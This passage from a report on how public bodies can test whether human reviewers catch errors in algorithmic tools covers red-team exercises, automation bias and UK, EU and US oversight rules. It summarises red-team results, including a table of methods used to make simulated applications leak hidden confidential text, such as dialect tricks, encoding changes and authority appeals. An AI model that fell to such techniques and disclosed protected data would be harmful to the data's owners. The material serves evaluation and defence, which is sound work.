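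Scores had more effect in Northampton County. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals there over 14 months. Supervisors who could see the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, but changed little for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities grew. The fall suggests that the score helped, though reports may have fallen partly because children in foster care no longer lived with their families.

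In both studies, officials responded mainly to the highest scores. The score mattered more in Northampton County, perhaps because supervisors there had it alongside the ordinary case records, whereas the Colorado teams opened it after their discussion. Differences between the counties, the tools and the decisions could also explain this.

Sometimes an accident makes a comparison possible without a planned trial. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large US county where a technical constraint allowed staff to see the score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. They had about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023 and used a method called difference-in-differences:

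effect of the score = (change in morning decisions) − (change in afternoon decisions)

Suppose that after the tool was introduced, the share of reports investigated rose from 40% to 47% in the morning and from 38% to 41% in the afternoon. The estimated effect would be 7 − 3 = 4 percentage points. Morning reports may always have been more serious, but this would not bias the estimate as long as the two sessions' rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

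### Reviewers who never see the score

DWP went further than Douglas County and hid the score altogether. In 2021 the campaign group Foxglove and the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People began investigating an algorithm they feared was unfairly targeting disabled people for benefit fraud checks. According to Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, DWP disclosed that the algorithm gives each claimant a risk score, but that the caseworkers reviewing the claims do not see it and receive a random mix of high-risk and low-risk cases.

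This blinding permits a fair comparison between the two groups of cases. Suppose caseworkers find a problem in 30% of the high-risk cases and 10% of the low-risk ones. If they knew the scores, they might search the high-risk files harder and find more problems as a result. Because they don't know the scores, the gap must come from the cases themselves or from details in the files that make caseworkers suspicious. Blinding also prevents caseworkers from deferring to the score.

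Foxglove concluded that the algorithm does not influence the outcome of a caseworker's review and ended its case. That is a fair reading of the disclosure, but an algorithm can still affect people by selecting who is reviewed. Suppose caseworkers wrongly find against 2% of the honest claimants they review, whatever their score. If an algorithm sends 10% of honest disabled claimants and 5% of other honest claimants for review, 20 in every 10,000 of the first group will receive a wrong decision, compared with 10 in every 10,000 of the second. Everyone selected also has to go through the review.

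Because caseworkers don't see the score, this arrangement doesn't test for automation bias. The results would not show how caseworkers would respond if DWP later decided to show them the score. To find out, DWP would have to show the score on a random half of cases. Blinding may also be imperfect. If nine in ten cases in the queue were high-risk, caseworkers could reasonably suspect every case they received.

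DWP uses the same kind of blinding for its Universal Credit advances model, mixing high-risk requests with a randomly chosen control group. By comparing officials' decisions on the two groups, DWP found that the model was about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. The model's fairness assessment found large disparities by age and nationality.

That ratio helps in deciding whether to keep the model, but it does not measure how often the model is wrong. If officials declined 2% of the random requests, they would decline about 6% of the high-risk ones, and 94% of the people flagged would have done nothing to justify a refusal. If they declined 20% of the random requests, they would decline about 60% of the high-risk ones. Trendall reports that officials rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, which saved less than £5 million. Nobody outside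 DWP can calculate a rejection rate from this, because DWP withholds the number of referrals, saying it could help fraudsters. When the model flagged a request and an official then approved it, the person typically waited a day longer for their money than people whose requests went through automatically.

MPs have had little success getting such figures. In October 2026 Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion officials had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. DWP answered that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This may be accurate, since officials who receive a flagged advance request are deciding on a payment, not opening a fraud investigation. But it meant DWP gave none of the figures he had asked for.

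The same questions now apply to the model DWP is testing to choose which Universal Credit claims to review. These Targeted Case Reviews look for claims that may be incorrect. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that the claimant may be receiving too much or too little, or there may be fraud. IBTimes UK reported in November 2026 that DWP says staff will make all decisions, while researchers warn that some claimants could be at a disadvantage.

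A live test of this kind could provide evidence about both the model and the staff. DWP could mix the claims the model selects with claims picked at random, hide from reviewers which is which, and publish the share of each group that they correct. It should count underpayments as well as overpayments, because otherwise a model that was good at finding people who were owed money would look like a failure.

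### Summaries of referrals about unsafe workers

Reviewers can't be blinded to a tool's output when that output is meant for them to read. The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) decides whom to bar from regulated roles with children or vulnerable adults, and it now gives its caseworkers AI summaries of the referrals it receives. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) describes the transparency record that the DBS published in October 2026. UK central government departments must publish such records for their algorithmic tools, and the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* encourages other public bodies to do the same.

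The tool summarizes the evidence in a referral and cites the source document for each point. The summary appears when a caseworker first opens the case. About 16 caseworkers use it to sort roughly 1,200 cases a month, or about 75 each. They must still review the source documents and make all the decisions.

The record contains no figure for the summaries' accuracy. According to the record, testing used invented data, then 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, then about 140 real cases. When testers find no faults in n cases, the 95% upper limit on the true fault rate is about 3/n. Even if they had found none in the real cases, that limit would have been 3/140, or 2.1%, which would mean up to about 26 faulty summaries a month. Public bodies can publish error rates, as DWP did in the record for its urgent-message tool.

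The DBS lists over-reliance as a risk. Its remedies are training, guidance, mandatory review of the source material, management oversight and quality assurance. Illingworth's objection that these amount to telling people to rely on the tool less is not quite fair, because quality assurance can involve a second person checking the work. But none of these remedies measures how often caseworkers notice a faulty summary, and training, guidance and mandatory review all depend on caseworkers' vigilance, which automation bias weakens.

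Illingworth's point about omissions is stronger. Automated checks test whether each statement in the summary follows from the passages the tool retrieved, but not whether the tool retrieved the right passages. If the tool misses a page that describes an earlier complaint, the summary can still pass every check, with every citation correct.

Later safeguards mainly catch errors that count against the person under review. Someone the DBS is minded to bar receives the evidence and has eight weeks to respond, so they may spot a false statement about themselves. If a caseworker closes a case because the summary left out an earlier complaint, that person has no reason to object. A count of successful challenges would therefore miss the errors that leave a dangerous person free to work with children. To find them, the DBS would have to plant omissions in test cases or have someone reread a sample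 of closed cases without the summary.

Transparency records are also incomplete. Trendall found that DWP had withheld 17 fields from its record for the advances model. According to Illingworth, neither of the Home Office's two AI tools for asylum casework appears on the public register.

### Records that make later tests possible

A public body should decide what to record before it introduces a tool, because it can't reconstruct most of this information later. The table lists the main records and their uses.

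| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The files as the tool received them, with the version of the model and its instructions | Running the same case again after an update |
| The exact output the reviewer saw, and when they saw it | Separating cases where the reviewer followed the tool from cases where they had already decided |
| Cases with no output, and the reason | Comparing decisions made with and without the tool |
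| The documents the reviewer opened, and for how long | Telling a reviewer who missed an error from one who never looked |
| The final decision and a short reason | Finding out whether overrides rest on information the tool lacked |
| A coded identifier for the reviewer, with their length of experience | Measuring differences between reviewers |
| Appeals, corrections and later events | Checking some of the decisions against what happened next |

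Recording reasons for decisions is useful only if reviewers give them for acceptances as well as rejections. An office that asks for reasons only for overrides won't learn why reviewers accept recommendations, and it makes overriding more work than agreeing. Beck and colleagues found that people rejected fewer suggestions when rejecting one took extra effort.

Saved inputs and outputs can also help researchers study how staff respond to a tool's errors. After Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a risk score for child-welfare reports, it discovered that a technical glitch had been miscalculating some of the inputs, so staff had seen wrong scores in some cases. In effect, this was an unplanned test with errors inserted into live work. Researchers could examine how staff responded only because there was a record of both the scores staff saw and the scores they should have seen.

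Logs alone still aren't enough to distinguish the three imaginary offices with the same 4% override rate. To tell them apart, experts should re-decide a random sample of accepted recommendations without seeing the tool's output or the original decision. In a sample of 200, they would expect to find about three wrong decisions in office A, 38 in office B, and at most one in office C. They should also re-decide a sample of overrides. In office A, 35 in 40 overrides would be right, compared with only 8 in 40 in office C.

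The body also needs a baseline of decisions made without the tool. The simplest way to get one is to keep a sample of complete files and decisions from the months before the tool is introduced, and have experts assess those too. If the tool is already in use, the body can withhold the tool's output on a small random share of cases, as happened in the afternoon sessions because of the technical constraint in the county Haim and Vaithianathan studied.

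## Red-team exercises run with public bodies

People in a red-team exercise try to cause failures that might not appear in records of ordinary work. Since 2024, public bodies in the United States and Singapore have helped run several such exercises, and a UK government team has used written scenarios to look for problems among staff. None of these exercises gave officials wrong recommendations to see whether they would accept them, so none measured how often officials catch such errors. They do offer experience in recruiting testers, scoring their attempts and checking their findings.

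### NIST's online exercise

Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe three public exercises that Humane Intelligence, an American nonprofit, ran with government agencies. Several co-authors worked for the organisers, so this is an insiders' account.

The first exercise took place online in September and October 2024, as part of a pilot evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Any US resident aged 18 or over could enter, and 457 people enrolled. The organisers invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as engineers and security specialists.

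In NIST's red-teaming exercise (NIST, 2025), participants tried to make chatbots break the rules of three everyday tasks, each used as a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk.

| Task | What red teamers tried to make the chatbot do | Risk it stood for |
|---|---|---|
| TV guide | Give away the plot of a series | Revealing private or dangerous information |
| Meal planner | Suggest food that broke the user's dietary requirements | Harmful bias and other failures of personalisation |
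| Travel planner | Give false travel information | Stating falsehoods with confidence |

A chatbot also broke the rules if it withheld information it was allowed to give, because otherwise a chatbot that refused every question would have had a perfect record.

Red teamers reported how many of their attacks had worked, and NIST also had annotators read the conversations. Four annotators made 964 judgements about whether a chatbot had broken its rules. They answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. In the other 223 cases, they had already answered no to a preliminary question or said they couldn't tell. After calibration, the count was 49 yes and 218 no. Yes answers therefore made up 29% of definite answers before calibration and 18% after it, though the two sets may not cover the same conversations. Even with rules this simple, annotators often couldn't decide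 whether a chatbot had broken them. Testing with planted errors avoids most of this difficulty, because testers know the right answer beforehand.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that the full pilot covered seven applications from five organisations. NIST tested them with scripted prompts, with red teamers, and with "field testers" who used them as members of the public would. It then scored each application's risk from 0 (lowest) to 10 (highest). The table shows the scores for three of the applications.

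| | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary use | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

The TV guide got its worst score in ordinary use and the meal planner got its worst with scripted prompts, so red teaming alone would have made both look safer. These comparisons are rough because each kind of testing used a somewhat different set of questions. The scores are even less suitable for ranking the applications. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) explain in *Branching Out* that, without measures of uncertainty, such scores are better for describing a system than for comparing it with others.

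The field testing came closest to testing reviewers. Field testers reported whether the chatbot had revealed spoilers, suggested unsuitable food or given false information, and annotators also judged field-test conversations. A gap between their judgements could reveal failures that the testers had not noticed. For the TV guide, the testers' answers about spoilers gave a risk score of 0, while the annotators' judgements about broken rules gave 3.26. But the annotators also counted information that the chatbot had wrongly withheld, so the gap may not be due to spoilers that the testers missed.

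NIST plans to design the two sets of questions together in future, which would make this comparison more useful. In September 2026, it published a manual for planning similar evaluations.

### An exercise whose report never appeared

Humane Intelligence held a second exercise in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. Kennedy and colleagues say the organisers chose the red teamers from the 30 highest scorers in the online exercise. Choosing this way helps find skilled attackers, but they are unlikely to resemble an office's ordinary staff.

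The red teamers formed two teams and attacked systems that four companies had volunteered. They tried to cause harms in six categories from NIST's framework for the risks of generative AI, and assessed whether the categories were useful. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, says they found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. They also reportedly found some of NIST's categories too vague to use.

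A participant confirmed in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the report on the exercise never came out. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. In July 2025 the administration's AI action plan called for this kind of testing.

Without the report, outsiders can't check how the organisers counted the 139 methods. Company representatives attended the exercise and may have fixed some of the weaknesses, but there is no public record of any fixes. A public body that hires a red team should agree in advance who will publish the results and when.

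### Singapore's two exercises

In November and December 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's digital industries, worked with Humane Intelligence to test four language models for cultural bias. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, partner institutes in nine countries helped choose 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology, who took part in person. More than 300 other people joined online.

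Before the exercise, the experts worked out which stereotypes mattered most in their own countries. Those from India added caste to the list, for example, and those from South Korea added physical appearance. Annotators then judged the models' answers using a guide that defined what counted as harmful and explained how to treat borderline cases.

IMDA told the experts to write as ordinary users rather than as attackers. In half a day they obtained 1,335 biased answers, 86% of which took only one prompt each. Prompts in regional languages produced 69% of the biased answers, and prompts in English produced the rest.

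IMDA rightly calls these results "indicative signals". The scoring encouraged participants to use single prompts, because these are easier to turn into automated tests, so the 86% figure partly reflects the scoring. The language figures mean little without the number of attempts in each language. If participants wrote 69% of their prompts in regional languages, the models were no more likely to give a biased answer in those languages than in English.

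A second exercise, in January 2026, scored attacks more objectively. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes how institutes in 14 countries nominated more than 80 people with backgrounds in AI, security, linguistics and sociology. After a practical training session, the participants spent three hours trying to make seven simulated applications leak confidential data, in English and in a regional language. Each application contained hidden text that was different for every participant. Participants scored only by submitting their own hidden text, so nobody had to judge whether an attack had worked, and copying someone else's answer earned no points.

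This time IMDA also reported success rates per attempt.

| Method of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the intent behind differences in language or dialect | 48% | 59% |
| Changing how the text was written or encoded | 22% | 53% |
| Appealing to politeness or authority | 38% | 26% |
| Presenting the request as a different task | 46% | 47% |

The applications were much weaker in regional languages against one method and somewhat stronger against another. Everyone got at least one leak in each language, but only six people succeeded with every application in both languages.

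Identical prompts sometimes produced a leak and sometimes didn't, which is another reason to run each test case several times.

After the first exercise, IMDA said it would use the data to build automated tests for cultural bias. After the second, it concluded that developers can't secure an application in other languages just by improving its safeguards in English. The applications were simulations, so there was no live service to repair.

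### The UK's written scenarios

Government Communications, a team in the UK Cabinet Office, looked for a different kind of failure when it introduced Assist, a generative AI tool for government communications staff. In the desk exercise behind its 2025 publication, *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit*, the team wrote short stories about well-meaning staff and used them to work out what could go wrong, without attacking the tool.

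One story is about Sarah, a hiring manager whose AI tool scores job applications and gives a brief reason for each score. Her organisation requires managers to check the scores but makes the training optional. Sarah finds the scores and reasons plausible and changes nothing. She assumes her employer would not have provided an unreliable tool. If many managers do the same, the check becomes a formality and any bias in the tool carries over into hiring.

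In another story, an analyst on a tight deadline checks AI research only for obvious errors before copying it into a briefing. Colleagues are already citing the briefing when someone discovers that it is wrong.

The toolkit traces Sarah's case to four ordinary decisions. Her organisation bought the tool and made training optional, and she trusted the scores and did not ask for a second assessor. Changing any of these decisions might have prevented the harm, but testing the tool alone would not have revealed them.

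Government Communications sorts such risks into six categories:

- quality assurance, when people use inaccurate or mediocre output
- task-tool mismatch, when people use a tool for something it does badly
- perceptions, emotions and signalling, such as staff fearing for their jobs
- workflow and organisational challenges, such as extra work or lost skills
- ethics, including breaches of legal rights
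- human connection and technological over-reliance, when a tool replaces people in roles that need them

The team listed more than 100 possible risks for Assist, using surveys, interviews, a random sample of users' anonymised prompts, and questions about each category. It ranked them by likelihood and severity and kept 33 to monitor. It then introduced measures such as ready-made prompts and briefings for senior managers, and met every two weeks to review the risks.

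The rankings were educated guesses, which the team revised as it learned more. The exercise can't show how many real managers behave like Sarah. To find out, an organisation could plant wrong scores among the applications and require a random half of the managers to take the training first.

Government Communications classes red teaming as a technical measure for making the tool safer. It accepts that red teaming might help with risks like the one in Sarah's story, but considers it unlikely to give comprehensive protection without a framework that covers the full range of risks. This is a fair criticism of red teams that attack only the model, but a red team could also test the risk in the story directly by trying to get Sarah to accept a wrong score.

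### The criticism that red teaming neglects people

Most of these exercises concentrate on the model, which Majumdar and colleagues criticise AI red teams for doing. They want red teams to examine an organisation's incentives, procedures and monitoring too. They also argue that red teaming is only for show unless someone tracks each problem, fixes it and checks that the fix has not caused new ones.

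Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, concluded from the 2023 exercise at DEF CON that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate prompts and more about chatbots that confirm their users' misconceptions, according to ITPro Today. IMDA's first exercise moved in this direction by having people write as ordinary users, but it examined only the models' answers and not what anyone did with them.

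Gillespie and colleagues also criticize the conditions red teamers work under. Some are employees who may be unable to refuse the work or speak publicly about it, while others are outsourced workers with few protections or unpaid volunteers. They may have to imagine themselves as harassers or terrorists and then read the disturbing output. Gillespie and colleagues compare them with social media moderators, some of whom developed post-traumatic stress disorder. There is little direct research on red teamers, so the comparison is mainly a reason to study them. The same risk could arise in an asylum or child-welfare office, where people preparing test cases might spend weeks reading about torture or abuse.

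Pay for red-teamers can be low. In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a month-long competition to make AI agents misbehave. Gray Swan (2025) reports that participants found 62,000 successful attacks and shared $171,800 in prizes, or less than $3 per attack.

Kennedy and colleagues, who organise public exercises, argue that a company's own red team may be too uniform and may look only for harms the company has already defined. Public recruitment brings in people who may define harm differently, and it helps small companies that can't afford a red team. It is a good answer to who should do the testing, but a more varied group of attackers can still overlook the people who review the tool's recommendations.

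NIST responds by adding field testing. In GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's Mark Przybocki says human testers can help reveal effects that "relate to AI use in its operating environment". This comes closer to meeting the criticism, but the pilot's field testers were planning meals and trips rather than deciding other people's claims.

Attacking the model is still worthwhile because it shows testers which errors to plant. Majumdar and colleagues themselves want these attacks to continue alongside the broader work.

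### What a successful attack proves

A single well-documented red-team success proves that a tool can fail in a particular way, such as by leaving a second detention out of an asylum summary. Failed attempts prove much less, because a different attempt might have worked.

Even a success rate doesn't show how often a tool fails in ordinary use. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's centre for AI standards, describes such competitions as a way to assess security under adversarial pressure. Success rates are also hard to compare across exercises. In Gray Swan's competition, 3.4% of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, while the rates in IMDA's second exercise ranged from 22% to 59%. The two exercises had different participants, tasks and definitions of success, so the lower rate doesn't mean that Gray Swan's targets were safer.

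To estimate how many wrong decisions a failure will cause, an office needs three figures:

share of cases decided wrongly = t × q × (1 − h)

Here t is the share of real cases with the feature that triggers the failure, q is how often the tool fails on those cases, and h is the reviewers' catch rate. Suppose a red team finds that, in 40% of attempts, a tool merges two detentions into one when the interview jumps back and forth between them. If one transcript in 100 jumps this way, 10,000 cases will include 100 such transcripts and produce 40 faulty summaries. With a catch rate of 60%, caseworkers will miss 16 of them. If one transcript in ten jumps this way, they will miss 160.

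The red team has supplied only the 40% figure, which may be too high if the team used the most confusing transcripts it could write. The office can estimate t from a random sample of real files and h from a test with planted errors. NIST likewise looks to field testing, alongside the other methods, to learn "whether, how often, and for whom" a system does harm.

The calculation is less reliable for failures that people can trigger on purpose. If applicants discover that a certain sentence makes a tool overlook a missing document, t may be close to zero one month and much higher the next, once advisers have shared the sentence. An office should fix such a weakness after one successful attack, without waiting to find out how common it is.

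## Adapting the tests to a public body's duties

A public body running these tests has to follow rules on automated decisions, personal data and equal treatment, and the people it makes decisions about usually can't take their claims elsewhere. As of December 2026, most of the relevant rules call for a trained person with the power to disagree with the tool, but few call for evidence that this person catches the tool's mistakes.

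### What the law and official guidance require

The EU AI Act treats tools used in areas such as asylum, education and public services as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, the organisation that supplies the tool, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) suggests that this is the first cognitive bias EU law has mentioned explicitly. Article 26 requires the deployer, such as a benefits agency, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

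Neither article applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for high-risk tools in these areas. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain both articles.

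Even then, it will be arguable whether Article 14 requires anyone to test the reviewers. A provider could read it as requiring only a warning about automation bias in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because the article requires effective oversight, and nobody can tell whether a warning was effective without checking. Their reading is more natural, but the article specifies no test or catch rate. It is stricter about tools that identify people from biometric data such as faces, where at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Even that rule doesn't set how many false matches they must catch.

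The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the lender's decision depended decisively on the score, even if an employee could decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a body could satisfy the AI Act's rules on oversight and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. A good result in a test with planted errors would help such a body show that its reviewers do more than follow the tool.

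The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, has gone further than the legislation. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that adding a person to a decision doesn't alone improve the outcome. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, it advises organisations to treat the tool as if it were making the decisions itself. The EDPS's follow-up *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* comes closest to asking for the evidence this kind of testing produces. It includes an error detection rate, periodic tests of how well staff decide without the system, and regular "red team" anomalies with a record of how accurately and quickly staff respond. The checklist recommends this evidence but doesn't require it, because it is a self-assessment for EU institutions and not a formal compliance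 tool.

New UK rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, they replaced a general ban that had narrow exceptions with a more permissive system of safeguards. A decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", so its classification depends heavily on how "meaningful" is interpreted.

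The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, defines meaningful human involvement in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should consider the relevant data before the decision takes effect, understand the system's limitations and have the authority to change the outcome. The reviewer must do this for every decision, so spot checks are not enough. The organisation should also keep a record of the reviewer's involvement. In one example, an HR manager reviews data from an automated clocking-in system and then warns an employee about lateness. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, but the example does not address whether the manager would notice if the clock were wrong.

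The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May. In *AI and recruitment the ICO is watching*, Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year, before a statutory code of practice.

The ICO's audit advice in *Human review* lists "mystery shopping exercises" as an option to consider. Testers supply deliberately misleading information to make sure that the reviewer's input is meaningful. Evidence that organisations check outputs is much easier to find than evidence that their checks catch errors. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked automated outputs, but this figure doesn't show how many errors they found.

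*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025) presents a UK government framework for testing AI in public services, developed by a network of government testers. Departments can adapt the whole framework to their circumstances. Testing of major systems usually ends with a formal recommendation on whether to deploy them. The framework also warns that staff who serve as a safety backstop may lose the skills they need. One of its measures of human control is the override rate, which can't distinguish alert reviewers from inattentive ones.

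*Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), from the UK's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), sorts tools into four risk tiers. R1 covers uses such as internal searches, and R2 covers drafting assistants. For R3, which includes benefits triage, the paper calls for comprehensive red teaming. For R4, which covers decisions with legal consequences or effects on vulnerable groups, it calls for independent assurance and an external audit. Every service must have override and appeal routes that are "defined, tested and owned", but a department might meet this standard by showing only that the override button works.

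The CDDO's numerical standards apply only to the tool. An R3 tool must be right on at least 92% of test cases, which allows 80 wrong recommendations in 1,000. The tool meets that standard whether reviewers catch 60% of those errors, leaving 32 wrong decisions, or only 10%, leaving 72.

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which set minimum practices for federal agencies' high-impact AI. This category includes tools whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people. Agencies must test these tools before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. The memorandum doesn't set a catch rate, and it doesn't bind state agencies, such as those that run food assistance.

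| Rule or guidance | Status | Does it require evidence that reviewers catch errors? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies to these tools from 2 December 2027 | It requires effective oversight but names no test |
| EDPS checklist | Voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions | No, but it recommends measuring error detection |
| UK GDPR and ICO guidance | Law in force, guidance in draft | No, but the ICO's audit advice suggests mystery shopping |
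| Boban's framework | Guidance that departments can adapt | No |
| CDDO operating model | Reference model for UK public services | It requires tested override routes, but the accuracy standards cover only the tool |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Issued to federal agencies in April 2025 | No |

### Checklists or experiments

Regulators still have to decide how to check that oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. An auditor can use a checklist to ask whether the reviewer has had training, knows about automation bias and can stop the system. Alternatively, researchers can run an experiment that measures how often reviewers using the system detect bad outputs and override them correctly.

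A checklist takes little effort, but an office could satisfy every item while its reviewers missed most of the tool's errors. An experiment measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it takes expertise and time, and its results may not apply in another office. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the answers are unclear. They also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always argue afterwards that it chose the best one possible.

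An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, argued that randomised trials should establish whether human oversight could work before anyone used a high-risk tool. If oversight couldn't prevent the tool's biases from affecting decisions, the author argued, nobody should use the tool in that form. Article 14 contains neither requirement. The author cited an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

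Laux and Ruschemeier accept that experiments could be the "gold standard", but the cost makes them doubt that legislators will demand experiments for every high-risk system. As a cheaper alternative, they propose a checklist that psychologists verify against current research.

Staff time is less of an obstacle for a large agency. If 30 reviewers with the tool and 30 without it each decide 40 cases, at half an hour per case, the test takes 1,200 hours. An agency that decides 200,000 claims a year at the same pace spends 100,000 hours on them, so the test would take 1.2% of that time. A small council would find it harder to spare the staff, although several councils with the same tool could share the test cases.

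An agency that waits for a legal dispute before testing its reviewers could also end up with weaker evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision can rarely show automation bias, and that repeating the process afterwards as an experiment would probably cost too much. A court would have to rely mainly on experts who examined the working conditions, for example by using time stamps to check how long each decision took. An agency that had already tested its reviewers could give the court their catch rate.

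But experiments can miss problems that a checklist would find. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In a training-room experiment, those advisers might have felt free to disagree with the algorithm and caught many of its errors. Asking them whether they could override it at work would have revealed the problem.

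An agency therefore needs to confirm that reviewers are free to disagree with the tool, and then test whether they do so when they should. For decisions as serious as benefits or asylum, it is reasonable to count human review as a safeguard only after it passes this test, because catch rates varied so widely in the experiments. The agency has to run the test with its own staff, since a supplier's trial can't reproduce their workload or their managers. The test will leave out some questions because testers can't always establish a right answer. Langer and colleagues note, for example, that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once.

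### Protecting claimants and staff

The safest tests use closed or invented cases, in a copy of the casework system that can't send letters or make payments. Closed cases are as messy as live ones, but the original decision may have been wrong, so independent experts should decide each case again before testers use it. If they find that the agency wrongly refused someone, it should reopen the claim as well as correct the answer used in the test. Closed files also contain personal data, so testers should remove names and other identifying details, and the agency's privacy assessment should cover the test. Invented cases avoid this privacy problem but may be tidier than real ones.

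In live work, testers can put a complete invented claim in the queue. They shouldn't alter the recommendation on a real claim, because even an error that someone catches in time may delay a payment. The EDPS checklist likewise limits planted anomalies to situations where they don't affect individuals or harm the operator's performance. Test cases also take reviewers away from real claims. Forty cases at half an hour each take 20 hours, so the agency should provide cover to keep claimants from waiting longer.

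Before the first test, the agency should agree with staff and their unions on what kinds of errors it will plant, who will see individual results and how long it will keep those results. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends involving workers' representatives in the design and use of such systems.

An agency that blames whoever missed an error may overlook the cause. The EDPS cites Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest person absorbs the blame for a system's failure much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent people automated debt notices, many employees processed the notices without proper review. But internal policies and performance targets had put volume ahead of accuracy, and disciplining the employees would not have changed those targets.

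When a reviewer misses a planted error, the EDPS checklist calls for finding out what went wrong and why, rather than finding a scapegoat. The cause might be too little time, a confusing screen or poor training. Individual scores based on a handful of errors mostly reflect chance, as the airport data showed, so managers should receive only team results and reviewers should see their own scores privately. If a score is worryingly low, the agency can have someone recheck a sample of that reviewer's recent decisions. This protects claimants without treating a score based on so few errors as proof of poor work.

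Claimants and welfare advisers should help choose which failures to test, because they know about mistakes that officials may never notice. Someone with two part-time jobs may know that officials often count one payslip twice, and someone with a fluctuating illness may know that a summary of a good week can make a claim look false. The agency should pay these people for their time. It should also ask them how much harm each mistake does, since a claimant may lose their home because of a three-week delay that looks minor to an official.

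### Contracts, independence and publication

An agency that buys a tool may need the supplier's permission to test it properly. The contract should give testers a copy of the version in use and let them change its output before it reaches the reviewer's screen. It should also give them the logs and require notice before the supplier changes the model. For an R3 tool, the CDDO operating model calls for a pause after such a change until the department has checked the tool again. The service could continue in the meantime if the agency still had access to the old version.

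Confidentiality clauses can prevent outsiders from helping. In 2020, the Royal Statistical Society offered to assist with a review of the algorithm that the exams regulator Ofqual used to standardise grades in England. According to the EDPS, the society faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. A contract should let independent testers report what they find, with an agreed delay for weaknesses that someone could exploit.

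The testers should not belong to the team introducing the tool. A team with a launch date may choose errors that are too easy to spot, even unintentionally. In the CDDO's model, a safety lead is accountable for red teaming, while the service owner is only consulted. The testers should choose the errors, keep the answer key and report directly to the official who decides whether to go ahead. They will need help from experienced caseworkers to write plausible errors, and could borrow these caseworkers from an office that isn't taking part.

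The EDPS supports publishing the results of tests of human oversight. An agency can safely publish the numbers of reviewers and planted errors, the catch and false-alarm rates with their margins of error, the unaided baseline, the version of the tool and the resulting decision. An overall catch rate would be of little use to a fraudster, but knowing that reviewers rarely open the second bank statement would be very useful. The agency should therefore give such details only to its auditors until it has fixed the problem, and should set a date for publishing them so that the delay doesn't become permanent.

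### How to set a pass mark from the consequences

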